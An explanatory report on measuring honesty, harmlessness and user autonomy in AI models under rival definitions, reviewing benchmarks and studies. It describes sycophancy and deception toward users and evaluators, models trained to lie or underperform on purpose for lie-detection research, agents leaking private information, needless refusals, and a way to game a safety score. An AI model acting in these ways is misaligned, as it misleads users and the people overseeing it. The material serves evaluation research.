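# Evaluating AI Models Under Several Rival Definitions of One Value

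## Why one value can yield several scores

Developers, researchers and regulators test AI models for values such as honesty, harmlessness and respect for a user's autonomy. Each value has more than one defensible definition, and a model that scores well under one can score badly under another. Evaluation under rival definitions means writing those definitions down, testing the model against each, and reporting all the scores with the reasons they differ. For example, studies of sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to flatter its users and agree with them, have ranked Google's Gemini models differently. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) found a Gemini model the most sycophantic of the three tested, while *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found another Gemini model the least sycophantic of eight.

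### Alignment evaluations and capability tests

An alignment evaluation tests how a model tends to behave with respect to a value, while a capability test measures what the model can do, such as solve an equation or write a working program. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) also distinguishes capabilities from "propensities", a word it uses because "alignment" is more loaded.

In a capability test, the evaluator tries to draw out the model's best performance, while in an alignment evaluation, the evaluator sets up a situation in which the model could act well or badly and records what it does. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 leading models this way, using 904 scenarios, on the principle that what a model does under test is better evidence of its values than anything it says about them.

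Capability and alignment still overlap, since a model cannot conceal a fact it does not know. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) measured the overlap for one narrow property, roughly how well a model identifies the task a user wants done. Capability explained 43% of the variation between models on one set of tasks and 50% on another. A component unrelated to capability explained a further 39% on each, though the evidence for it was stronger on the second set (p = 0.017) than on the first (p = 0.055). A capability score is therefore only a partial guide to this kind of alignment and a poor substitute for measuring it. The proportions for honesty or harmlessness could be quite different.

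Capability tests also tend to have an answer key that few people dispute. To test a value, someone must first decide which behaviour counts as a right answer, and reasonable people decide differently.

### From a value to a number

In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2024), Wallach, Desai and colleagues use four levels to describe how a value becomes a score. They adapted the levels from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier, and developed them in detail in *Position* (2025).

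The first level is the background concept, which is everything people understand by a word. For honesty, this includes saying true things, saying what one believes, leaving no false impression, admitting uncertainty and volunteering what the listener needs to know.

At the second level, the evaluator narrows all this to a systematized concept, or definition, which states precisely which behaviour counts for or against the value. The definition has to connect the value to something observable and specify how to combine separate observations into one result.

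The third level is the measurement instrument, which consists of the prompts, the judge and the scoring rule that turn behaviour into a number. The judge labels the responses and can be a person, a classifier or, very often, another language model. A definition and its instrument together make an operationalization.

The instance-level measurements come last. These are the labels on individual responses, which the evaluator usually averages into the published score.

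*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) shows the whole route for one definition of honesty, under which a statement is honest when it matches the model's belief. For each test item, let *b* be the model's belief and *s* the statement it makes. The honesty score is

H = (number of items where *s* = *b*) ÷ (number of items where the comparison is well defined).

"Belief" can be defined here without a theory of machine minds. In MASK, a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring method) built on a similar definition, a model's belief is the answer it gives to an ordinary prompt that does not pressure it to lie.

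Other evaluators compare a model's output with the facts. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) lists TruthfulQA and SimpleQA among the benchmarks of this type. Suppose a model wrongly believes that a bridge opened in 1932, and gives that date. The answer fails a definition that requires truth but meets one that requires a match with the model's belief. Now suppose that a user presses the model to say 1934, which happens to be correct, and it complies while still believing 1932. The new answer meets the first definition but fails the second. Better prompts or a better judge would not bring the two scores together, because the evaluators made different choices at the second level. The gap can be large. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 86.46% for accuracy and 68.99% for honesty.

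Evaluators can also agree on the definition and differ only at the third level, the instrument. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) used MASK's original code but replaced the judge, GPT-4o, with the cheaper GPT-5 mini. Its scores and earlier MASK scores therefore come from two different instruments for the same definition.

| Level | Evaluator A | Evaluator B | Evaluator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Honesty | Honesty | Honesty |
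| Definition | The statement is true | The statement matches the model's belief | The statement matches the model's belief |
| Instrument | Factual questions and an answer key | Questions with pressure to lie; GPT-4o as judge | The same questions; GPT-5 mini as judge |
| Measurement | "Correct" or "incorrect" for each answer | "Honest" or "dishonest" for each answer | "Honest" or "dishonest" for each answer |

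Changing how a value is measured can change scores considerably. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested 12 wordings of a judge's instructions for rating harmfulness on the same set of responses from six models. The resulting rankings mostly agreed, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.89 (1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones). The safest and least safe models kept their places under every wording, but several in the middle swapped. On requests involving copyright, changing only the wording moved the result by 39.6 percentage points.

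Disputes about definitions and disputes about instruments call for different remedies. If B and C get different scores, they can have people label a sample of responses and see which judge agrees with those people more often. A and B cannot settle their dispute this way, because the people labelling would need a definition before they could start. Wallach and colleagues call the dispute between B and C operational and the one between A and B conceptual. They want users, policymakers and affected communities to join the conceptual kind, which requires no engineering knowledge. They also point out that when two measures differ in both definition and instrument, we cannot tell from a gap between their scores which of the two caused it.

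It is getting easier to mistake a choice among constructs, the abstract properties that tests are meant to measure, for a choice of implementation. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026), written for economists, observes that AI has made new operationalizations easy to produce, and that a researcher picking among them may in fact be choosing among constructs.

The evaluator also chooses the range of situations from which to draw test cases, a choice that traditionally sits outside the four levels. *DecepEval* (2026) tested nine models for deception in pairs of neutral and "induced" conditions, where the induced condition added some incentive or pressure to deceive. Inducements increased deception in every model, and some models that did well under neutral conditions fell behind others they had beaten. Someone who takes honesty to mean honesty under temptation will care only about the induced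 results. An evaluator should therefore record the range of situations as a separate choice.

Much machine learning work skips the second level. Wallach and colleagues give the example of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used stereotyping benchmarks whose designers went from a loose description of a stereotype straight to collecting judgements from crowdworkers. Some workers may have counted a true generalization about a group as a stereotype while others did not, so the data can mix several unwritten definitions. The problem extends beyond stereotyping. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, recorded a contested definition for 225 of the phenomena they target, a widely agreed one for 203, and none for 27. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), summarizing that review, adds that slightly under half of the benchmarks came with no reported evidence or argument that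 they measured what they were meant to.

### Contested values

The philosopher W. B. Gallie gave a reason to doubt that evaluators will avoid this problem by agreeing on one definition of honesty. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), he argued that the proper use of some concepts "inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper uses". He held that these disputes can be genuine, with respectable arguments on each side, even though no argument resolves them.

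Gallie imagines a bowling championship with no points and no official judges. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, and another for swerve. Each team's supporters hold that their side plays best and try to win over the rest. A concept like "the champions" has five features. People use it to praise an achievement. The achievement has several parts. People can rank those parts in different orders without contradiction. New circumstances can change what counts as achieving it. Those who use the concept know that others use it differently, and they defend their own use against rival uses.

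Honesty plausibly has all five. People rank candour, accuracy and tact differently, and AI models raise cases that older accounts of honesty did not have to cover, such as a model playing a fictional character or keeping an operator's instructions confidential. But applying Gallie's idea to honesty extends it, since his examples were art, democracy, social justice and the Christian tradition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly extends it to "intelligence".

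There is survey evidence that competent people disagree in this way about at least one property of AI models. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked 106 researchers to rate how sycophantic 24 behaviours were. Nearly all (94.3%) considered sycophancy a significant problem in current systems, yet the reliability of a single researcher's ratings was only 0.184, where 1 would mean complete agreement. The average over all 106 was very stable, at 0.960, so the group as a whole ordered the behaviours clearly even though its members drew the boundary in different places. We cannot tell from the ratings alone whether the researchers had good reasons for their boundaries or were using a vague term loosely.

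The main criticism of Gallie is that two people who mean different things by "honesty" may have two concepts and no real disagreement. Gallie anticipated this objection, describing it as the suspicion that the teams in his example are not all playing the same game. He replied that rivals share a concept when their uses of it all descend from an exemplar whose authority they all accept, such as an early team that each side now tries to emulate in its own way.

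Later writers have found this reply hard to maintain. *Law as a Second-Order Essentially Contested Concept* (van der Burg, 2016) counts seven conditions in Gallie's full account. It reports that the first four are generally accepted but that many authors leave out the exemplar, as van der Burg does. Without the exemplar, the objection needs another answer. *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Pennanen, 2021), a book-length study of the debate, concludes that no concept is essentially contested because of its own structure. Pennanen argues that the contest comes from how people use a word. People facing a shared problem each propose a solution under the same name and try to persuade the others, and they may well have somewhat different concepts in mind.

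An evaluator needs only Pennanen's weaker claim. A hospital choosing an "honest" model to talk to patients has to make one decision, regardless of whether its doctors share a single concept of honesty or hold several. Here, a value is contested if its competent users disagree, for reasons, about what it requires. The dispute need not be permanent, and the definitions need not be equally good. As van der Burg notes, Gallie allowed that an argument from one side can have real force for the other.

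A contested value differs from a badly defined one. If the designers of an honesty test forget to specify how to score a refusal to answer, they can fix the omission with one sentence. But suppose two evaluators disagree about whether a model is dishonest when it stays silent about a discouraging fact that the user did not ask about. Each can write a precise rule, and they will still disagree, because one puts more weight on candour and the other on leaving the user to choose what to ask. Bowker and Atkinson, in *When I say … essentially contested concept* (2026), make this point about "professionalism" in medical training, where decades of effort have produced many definitions and no consensus. They write that greater precision cures vagueness, but that ranking one good above another is a moral judgement. They add that examiners must still pass or fail the trainee, and should state which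 conception they are using.

The two problems often occur together. *Rigor in AI* (2025) lists "value alignment" and "hallucination" among the terms that have competing definitions and that researchers often leave poorly specified. The evaluator should first make the wording more precise and see how much disagreement remains. Sometimes the remaining disagreement will come from using one name for two properties, and giving each its own name will end it. If people still defend different rules for the same decision, the evaluator has a reason to measure under each rule.

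*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) goes further and argues for including every possible metric of a concept, even metrics that are inconsistent with each other, because each captures part of the meaning that the others miss. This is a good argument against settling on one metric too early, but it doesn't help evaluators decide when to stop adding metrics.

### Three borrowed bodies of work

The methods for handling several definitions come mostly from outside AI. The oldest is construct validity, which the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). Psychologists measure properties they cannot observe directly, such as anxiety, so they have no true value to check a test against. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of such a property, called a construct. The two kinds of evidence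 that matter most here are that measures of one construct agree with each other (convergent validity) and that they do not merely track a different construct (discriminant validity). For instance, a measure of text that demeans social groups should not turn out to measure hostile text in general. Rival definitions complicate these checks because a test can be valid under one meaning of a word and invalid under another. Wallach and colleagues also warn that borrowing this reasoning does not justify giving models psychological tests designed for people.

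Researchers make many defensible choices between collecting data and publishing a result. In a multiverse analysis, which Sara Steegen and colleagues proposed in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (2016), the researcher runs the analysis under every reasonable combination of these choices and reports all the results. Each complete combination is a specification, so three definitions, four sets of prompts and two judges would give 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 specifications. A specification curve plots the results in order of size and marks the choices behind each one underneath, so readers can see which choices go with high or low results. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) draws curves of this kind for published empirical papers.

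In the third body of work, from 2016 and 2017, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues and, separately, Alexandra Chouldechova proved that several reasonable definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once except in special cases.

### How established the practice is

Researchers already use parts of this approach on AI models, and Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) come close to using all of it in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They ran three sycophancy benchmarks on three open models at each major stage of training and reported the scores side by side. The final version of one model, Tülu 3, abandoned correct answers under pushback in 45.7% of cases, sided with the user's stated opinion in 93.5%, and scored 74.0% on a measure of protecting the user's self-image. Training after the initial fine-tuning stage lowered the first score by 5.2 points, raised the second by 8.7 and barely changed the third.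 Whether that training made Tülu 3 more sycophantic therefore depends on the benchmark. The definitions may not explain all of the difference, because each benchmark also had its own prompts and judge model.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applies specification curves to safety benchmarks, with 18 main specifications and 384 exploratory ones. The 18 come from choices about which benchmarks and models to include and how to score unreadable answers, not from rival definitions of a value. Truong and Koyejo's textbook *AI Measurement Science* (2025) has a chapter on validity, although none of its section titles concerns competing definitions of one property.

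A search of research preprints up to November 2026 found no agreed standard for reporting one value under several rival definitions. The search did not cover standards bodies such as NIST and ISO or AI companies' own documents, where such a standard might exist. The individual techniques have been used on AI models to some extent, but the full procedure rests partly on analogy with psychology and the social sciences.

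### The steps in order

1. Write down the rival definitions of the value, each precise enough that two people applying it would label the same transcript alike.
2. Decide which definitions to include, and record the reasons for leaving any out.
3. Choose the prompts, response formats, judges and scoring rules, with more than one instrument per definition where the budget allows, and run every reasonable combination.
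4. Find out why the scores disagree, separating the effect of the definition from the effects of the instrument and of chance.
5. Check whether any model could satisfy all the definitions at once.
6. Compare the models, and separate the orderings that hold under every included definition from those that depend on a particular one.
7. Report every score with its definition and instrument, in enough detail for someone else to repeat the evaluation.

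## Writing down the rival definitions of honesty, harmlessness and autonomy

Most designers of AI benchmarks define what they measure, but many of their definitions are open to dispute. For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They found a definition of the target property in 78.2% of the articles and classed 47.8% of those definitions as contested. Alignment benchmarks, which made up 8.1% of the total, often had contested definitions, and the reviewers gave "harmlessness" as an example.

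The 47.8% is approximate because the review describes it in one place as a share of the definitions and in another as a share of all the benchmarks. Deciding whether a definition is contested also takes judgement. When the team reviewed 46 of the articles twice, agreement across all the questions averaged 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

The reviewers advise designers to state the definition they use, say what it leaves out, and measure the parts of a composite property separately. Where there is no consensus, they suggest adding a negative definition, which says what does not count. An evaluator can follow this advice by writing a short entry for each definition. Here is one for a belief-based definition of honesty:

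- Rule: the model does not assert anything that contradicts its own belief.
- Violation: under pressure, the model makes a statement that conflicts with the answer it gives to neutral versions of the same question.
- Not a violation: a sincere mistake, a refusal to answer, or a line of dialogue in a story that the user requested.
- Evidence: the model's answers to several neutral versions of the question.
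- Instrument: MASK, or another test that asks each question both with and without pressure.

The evidence line needs particular care because a judge can apply a truth-based rule with only an answer key, but applying a belief-based rule requires the model's answers from other conversations. Once the entry is written, two people should label the same few transcripts using only that entry. If they disagree, the violation line probably needs more detail.

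### Five definitions of honesty

Evaluators can choose from at least five definitions of honesty. *From Hallucination to Scheming* names tests for several of them, including AbstentionBench, which checks whether a model declines to answer questions it cannot answer, and Cheng and colleagues' ELEPHANT, which measures social sycophancy.

| Definition | Violation | Evidence needed | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
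| Truth: assert only what is true | Any false statement, even a sincere one | An answer key | TruthfulQA or SimpleQA |
| Belief: do not contradict one's own belief | A statement that conflicts with the model's neutral answer | Answers to neutral versions of the question | MASK |
| Ignorance: admit not knowing | A definite answer where the model has none to give | Questions that have no answer or that the model cannot answer | AbstentionBench |
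| Calibration: claim only as much confidence as the record supports | Stated confidence well above or below the share of correct answers | Many answers with stated confidence, and an answer key | Factual questions that also ask for a percentage confidence |
| Impression: do not create a false belief | An omission or framing that would mislead a reasonable reader | A list of relevant facts, and a judgement of what the reader would infer | ELEPHANT, for one kind of framing only |

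Calibration differs from the other four because it applies to a collection of answers. No single answer can be well or badly calibrated. The usual method sorts answers into groups by stated confidence and computes

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of all answers in the group) × |share correct − average stated confidence|.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 75 right, then gives another 100 at 60% confidence and gets 60 right. Its calibration error is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.075. A model that gets very few answers right can still have zero calibration error if its stated confidence is equally low.

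An invented exchange shows how far the verdicts can diverge. A user travelling in July asks a booking assistant about a hotel. The assistant replies that the hotel has a pool, the beach is 300 metres away, and the drive from the airport takes 40 minutes. It adds that it is 90% sure of each detail.

The evaluator knows more than the user does. The hotel's pool is shut for repairs until September, and a notice in the assistant's files gives that date. The beach is 500 metres away, but the assistant also says 300 metres whenever someone asks neutrally. The drive does take 40 minutes, but in repeated neutral tests the assistant answers 25, 40 and 70 minutes, so it was guessing. Of 1,000 earlier details that the assistant gave with 90% confidence, 896 were correct.

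| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Violation | The beach is 500 metres away |
| Belief | No violation | The pool and the distance match the neutral answers, and there is no stable belief about the drive to contradict |
| Ignorance | Violation | The assistant guessed the driving time and did not say so |
| Calibration | No violation | Details given at 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time |
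| Impression | Violation | A July traveller will expect to use the pool |

Each of the three violations concerns a different detail. A developer who corrected only the distance would satisfy the truth definition, but the user would still arrive to find the pool closed.

Some of these verdicts depend on edge cases that the entry has to settle. A stricter belief rule could count the driving time as a violation because the assistant asserted something it did not believe. A looser ignorance rule could accept "90% sure" as an admission of doubt.

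### What deception benchmarks leave out

Existing benchmarks are much better suited to catching the false distance than the silence about the pool. *Behavioral and Strategic Deception in Large Language Models* sorted 35 benchmarks by how a model's output misleads: commission (stating something false), omission (leaving out something relevant) or pragmatic distortion (saying things that are technically true but mislead through framing, emphasis or implication). All 35 tested commission, and none targeted pragmatic distortion.

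A larger, later version of the survey, *From Hallucination to Scheming*, covers 50 benchmarks and finds much the same result. All of them test commission, which this version calls fabrication, and 18% test omission. Three touch on pragmatic distortion, but none focuses mainly on it. ELEPHANT is one of the three because a model can fail it by accepting a user's framing without stating anything false. The categories came from patterns in existing research, so another team might sort some benchmarks differently, but they would probably still find far more benchmarks for fabrication than for omission or pragmatic distortion.

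The gap exists for practical reasons. Someone has to decide in advance what the model should have said to test omission, and predict what a reader would infer to test distortion. *From Hallucination to Scheming* suggests building parallel versions of a factual test that use the same facts to check whether the model states them correctly, reports all the relevant ones, and frames them fairly. For the hotel, one version would check the distance, another whether the assistant mentions the closure, and a third whether it advertises a pool that nobody can use.

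The survey also suggests that each entry should state whom the model must not mislead. The potential target of deception is users in 76% of the benchmarks, evaluators in 16%, and developers or the training process in only 6%. A model that is honest with users might still mislead the people testing it.

The other choice is whether a violation requires intent. *From Hallucination to Scheming* defines deception as output that systematically creates or maintains false beliefs, whatever the cause. Suppose a model tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical support when it does not. The model may lack the facts, may have learned in training that agreement earns approval, or may be pursuing a goal such as keeping the user engaged. The output is the same in all three cases. To count only the goal-directed case, an evaluator needs evidence that the model has the goal, represents misleading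 the user as a way to achieve it, and chose the output for that reason, but few transcripts contain all of this evidence.

### Establishing what a model believes

The main objection to belief-based definitions of honesty is that the evaluator has to establish what the model believes before calling a statement a lie. Two studies from 2026 show how hard this is.

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a 2026 study on Anthropic's alignment research blog, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues define a lie as a statement that the model knows to be false. They asked openly available models questions in a neutral setting, asked them again under pressure, and looked for contradictions. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples across 12 settings and eight families of models.

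The researchers first labelled cases using simple signals, such as whether a model changed its answer after the user expressed an opinion. They then had GPT-5 judge each case again using the transcripts, correct answers and other records. About 25% of the labels changed, including 46% of those for "self-sycophancy", in which a model favours text presented as its own. Some of the supposed lies were probably random variation, since adding a hint can push a model's answer towards or away from the hint.

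The 25% measures disagreement between two labelling methods. It isn't an error rate, because GPT-5 also makes mistakes. Hopkins and colleagues chose GPT-5 because it agreed most often with a human annotator, but that comparison used at most ten examples of each kind of lie. They say they find it difficult to trust even their best labels.

A contradiction can also be real without being a lie. A model with little confidence in its answer may simply follow the wording of the question. A model playing a company spokesperson may hold different beliefs while in the role, or may internally represent its words as a performance. In one setting, researchers gave models examples in which a star marked the correct option, then put the star beside a wrong one. The models often chose the starred option and justified it with reasons from the subject matter, without mentioning the star. That explanation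 is false, but a model with no access to the cause of its choice would be making up a reason without concealing anything.

The judge's instructions in this study did not match its definition of a lie. They list ten kinds of lie, including factual errors, omissions, exaggerations and statements that are "technically true but misleading". They also tell the judge not to infer intent, yet define an omission as deliberate. A judge following them could apply the truth definition to one response, the belief definition to the next and the impression definition to a third, so the lie rate would have no single meaning. An evaluator can avoid this by checking every line of the judge's instructions against the definition's entry.

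The second study, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, looked at "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to lie so that they can test lie detectors. It points out that a model trained to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes the sky is not green. The model might instead have come to believe the claim, or might have learned the sentence as a reflex.

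They surveyed seven families of these models and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. The developers of three families had not tried to check. The evidence was strongest for the family of models that assume the user has a particular gender but deny knowing it. Even in that family, a model meant to assume a female user assumed a male user in 23% of new situations.

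Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models of their own and checked in two ways whether each held its intended belief. They looked for the belief in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. For some models, they also asked new questions that were relevant to the belief but did not mention it. One asked for a translation into French, where the speaker's gender changes the spelling. The models given a belief about gender acted on it in 60% of cases with one underlying model and 78% with another. Models trained to underperform at mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of new mathematics questions.

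This approach is partly circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can verify only those lies that some method can detect. This circularity helped a judge that read the chain of thought reach a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance, because the researchers had kept cases in which the model's beliefs were visible there. Three other detectors, which relied on the model's internal activity or the probabilities of its answers, had medians of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies that came from instructions in a prompt, but these fell to between 0.50 and 0.65 on the models trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

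These findings do not rule out belief-based definitions. The survey covered models built for testing detectors, whereas an ordinary honesty test can use well-known facts that a model states readily. But the findings cast much more doubt on the claim that a model lied than on the claim that it contradicted itself under pressure. Hopkins and colleagues similarly argue that if a model gives one answer neutrally, gives the opposite under pressure and then insists on it, something has gone wrong whether or not we call it lying.

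An evaluator can define belief as a stable answer to neutral questions, and describe the score as consistency under pressure unless there is further evidence of belief. This requires asking each neutral question several times, leaving out items with unstable answers and reporting how many were left out. Role-play items should have their own score. Cooney and colleagues also recommend checking beliefs in several contexts and avoiding checks that might change the belief, such as starting the model's reply with part of the answer. Evidence can come from the model's outputs, internal activity or training history, but they consider none of these sufficient alone.

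Under the impression definition, evaluators need to know what the user will believe after reading the response, rather than what the model believes. They can at least study this directly, by showing the response to people and asking them what they believe.

### Four definitions of harmlessness

Definitions of harmlessness differ over where the harm lies. It could be in the words of a response, the help those words give a wrongdoer, the actions of an AI agent, or a refusal to help someone with a legitimate need.

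| Definition | Violation | Evidence needed | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | The response contains dangerous, illegal, hateful or unethical material | The response | A classifier or judge that rates the text |
| Usable help | The response gives a wrongdoer relevant, practical assistance | The request, the response, and enough expertise to tell whether the help would work | A judge that checks whether the response is unsafe, relevant and useful |
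| Consequences | An agent takes an action that harms someone, even if the request was innocent | A record of the agent's actions and of the files, messages and calendars it changed | BARC-Bench |
| Needless refusal | The model declines or stalls on a request that it could safely fulfil | Requests that people have confirmed to be harmless | The refusal rate on those requests |

Suppose a user asks how to break into a neighbour's house, and the model cheerfully agrees but describes a method that could not work. The reply violates a rule against harmful content because it endorses burglary, but it passes a rule against usable help because the method is useless to the burglar.

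Judges' instructions differ in this way in practice, as *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) shows. One set of instructions it examines asks whether a response is free from harm, racism, toxicity and illegality. Another tells the judge to label a response unsafe only if it contains harmful content that addresses the request in specific detail, and to ignore an opening such as "Sure". *HarmMetric Eval* counts a response as harmful only if it is unsafe, relevant and useful.

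They used this definition to test nearly 20 harmfulness metrics on more than 3,500 pairs of prompts and responses. For each harmful prompt, the dataset has several harmful responses and eight harmless ones, which are safe, irrelevant or useless. A metric scores high if it ranks the harmful responses above the harmless ones. The best metric scored 0.823 out of 1. ROUGE and METEOR, two older methods that compare a response's wording with a reference text, beat the language-model judges.

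The language-model judges tended to overrate the harm of empty agreement, in which a model says yes to a harmful request but supplies nothing useful, even when instructed to treat such replies as harmless. An evaluator who uses the usable-help definition may therefore get scores closer to those the harmful-content definition would give. Including a few of these empty replies among the test responses will reveal the problem. The ranking of metrics in *HarmMetric Eval* also depends on one definition of harm, so a judge designed to find hateful language could do badly there and still detect hateful language well.

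A judge that reads only the text can also miss harm from an agent (a model that uses tools to carry out tasks). In an example from *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026), a manager asks an agent to book a meeting about putting an employee on a formal improvement plan. Booking the meeting is fine, but if the agent names the plan in a calendar entry that the whole company can see, it reveals the employee's situation to their colleagues. A filter for toxic language would not flag the entry.

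The benchmark has 110 tasks of this kind, set in nine simulated workplaces. Every request has a legitimate purpose, and the agent has to work out the limits from documents, messages or ordinary social expectations. Each agent attempted each task five times. If v = 1 marks an attempt with at least one unsafe action and v = 0 an attempt without any, the safety score is

(number of tasks where v = 0 on all five attempts) ÷ (number of tasks).

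GPT-6 Astra scored 72.7%, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 37.3%, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 23.6% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.1%. The order depends partly on the scoring rule. When Li and colleagues required only one safe attempt out of five, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 51.8%, ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 46.4%. An entry for harmful consequences should therefore say whether one violation in several attempts fails the task.

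The workplaces are simulated, so the "consequences" that Li and colleagues count are actions a task's scoring guide classes as harmful, not actual damage. They also wrote the first tasks so that GPT-5.6 Sol would act unsafely in two out of three runs, then used those tasks to generate more. The scores therefore do not estimate how often agents cause harm in everyday work.

Li and colleagues count an attempt as safe if the agent stops and asks the user for a decision before doing anything harmful. They chose this rule because they wanted to know how often agents act unsafely. Under this rule, an agent could score 100% by asking for clarification on every task and never completing any.

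People who define harmlessness differently will disagree about whether a needless refusal is a harm or only a failure to be useful. A patient who cannot get an ordinary answer about a medicine may be worse off, so some people will want the harmlessness score to include needless refusals. Others will want it to include only damage that the model causes. *BARC-Bench* can partly serve both definitions, because the request does not conflict with any safety limit in 91 of its 110 tasks. An evaluator could report how often each agent stops on those tasks, though a person would need to check the results because some of the tasks may still call for the user's decision. It makes sense to keep this figure separate from the others, since refusing more often can reduce one kind of harm while increasing another.

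### Three definitions of a user's autonomy

The value at issue here is the autonomy of the person using the model. AI research also uses "autonomy" for an agent's ability to work without human intervention, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) does. Evaluators can define the user's autonomy in three ways.

Under one definition, a model respects the user's autonomy by following their stated wishes. It violates this definition if it replaces the user's goal with another, or guesses at a goal it could have asked about. Evaluators check for violations by reading the user's request and the model's response.

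Another definition of autonomy is that the model does not steer the user's opinions or values. The model violates it by pressing the user towards a view the user did not ask it to argue for. The evaluator needs to know what the user valued beforehand, so a test can have a simulated user state this.

Another definition of autonomy requires the model to protect the user's capacity to decide. A model violates it by doing the user's thinking on a matter where their own judgement counts, or by encouraging dependence. A single response is weak evidence, because dependence develops over time.

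These definitions conflict when a tired user asks a model to decide whether they should quit their job. The model should choose under the stated-wishes definition, but help the user reach a decision under the capacity definition. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), who call human agency a "contested notion", include this situation in *HumanAgencyBench*, which measures six behaviours that support agency, using 500 simulated requests for each. OpenAI's o3 scored each response by starting at ten points and deducting some for each fault. The right-hand column below matches each behaviour to the nearest definition of autonomy, a grouping that is not part of the benchmark.

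| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Mean score, 25 models | Nearest definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask Clarifying Questions | Makes a request that lacks crucial information | 24.2% | Stated wishes |
| Avoid Value Manipulation | Puts an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of money or another ordinary benefit | 42.1% | No steering |
| Correct Misinformation | Sends a passage containing one false claim | 39.6% | Capacity to decide |
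| Defer Important Decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision and promises to act on it | 39.2% | Capacity to decide |
| Encourage Learning | Asks for guidance on a problem without the answer | 33.5% | Capacity to decide, and stated wishes |
| Maintain Social Boundaries | Proposes a close personal or professional relationship | 33.0% | Capacity to decide |

Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but were the worst at avoiding value manipulation, with a mean of 25.1% against 56.2% for Meta's. They did better than Meta's at deferring important decisions, with 59.5% against 30.3%. A buyer who defines autonomy as freedom from steering would rank these developers differently from one who defines it as keeping important decisions with the user.

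Sturgeon and colleagues test value manipulation only with odd values, such as a preference for certain numbers or colours, because political and religious values would bring in conflicts between people's interests. A high score therefore shows that a model respects users' harmless, odd preferences, but is little evidence of whether it steers users on politics.

People also disagreed about how to apply the scoring criteria. When 468 online workers assessed 900 of the responses, individual workers' scores agreed poorly with the average of the other workers' scores (0.320, where 1 is perfect agreement). The o3 judge agreed better with the average human score (0.583). The workers' low agreement may reflect real differences over what agency requires, but it may also come from haste or lack of expertise.

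In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. They define people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. In one of their examples, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI model might convince the person that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into ranking economic needs above nature, or draft a public comment that misstates their view.

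Transcripts rarely reveal a user's real values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They looked for three patterns and rated each as none, mild, moderate or severe:

- Reality distortion potential: the model could distort the user's beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion.
- Value judgement distortion potential: the user hands moral judgements to the model.
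- Action distortion potential: the user hands over decisions or actions that express personal values.

Severe reality distortion potential, the most common severe pattern, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user expressing regret over a message the model had written. They found actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, since many users who regret following advice will not return to say so.

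Claude Opus 4.5 produced the ratings, and more than 95% of them fell within one level of a human's rating. That is a loose standard, because the scale has only four levels and one level separates a moderate case from a severe one.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, so user satisfaction is poor evidence for autonomy under the no-steering and capacity definitions. It may be better evidence under the stated-wishes definition, because some people want to hand decisions over.

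Sharma and colleagues also reject part of the capacity definition. They do not count the loss of a skill as disempowering in itself. Their example is someone who relies on GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars. They think the loss matters only if the person needed the skill to see the world accurately or to act on personal values. They treat deference the same way, since a patient can reasonably rely on a doctor. In *HumanAgencyBench*, by contrast, a model loses points for making a major life decision for a user, even if the decision suits that user's values perfectly.

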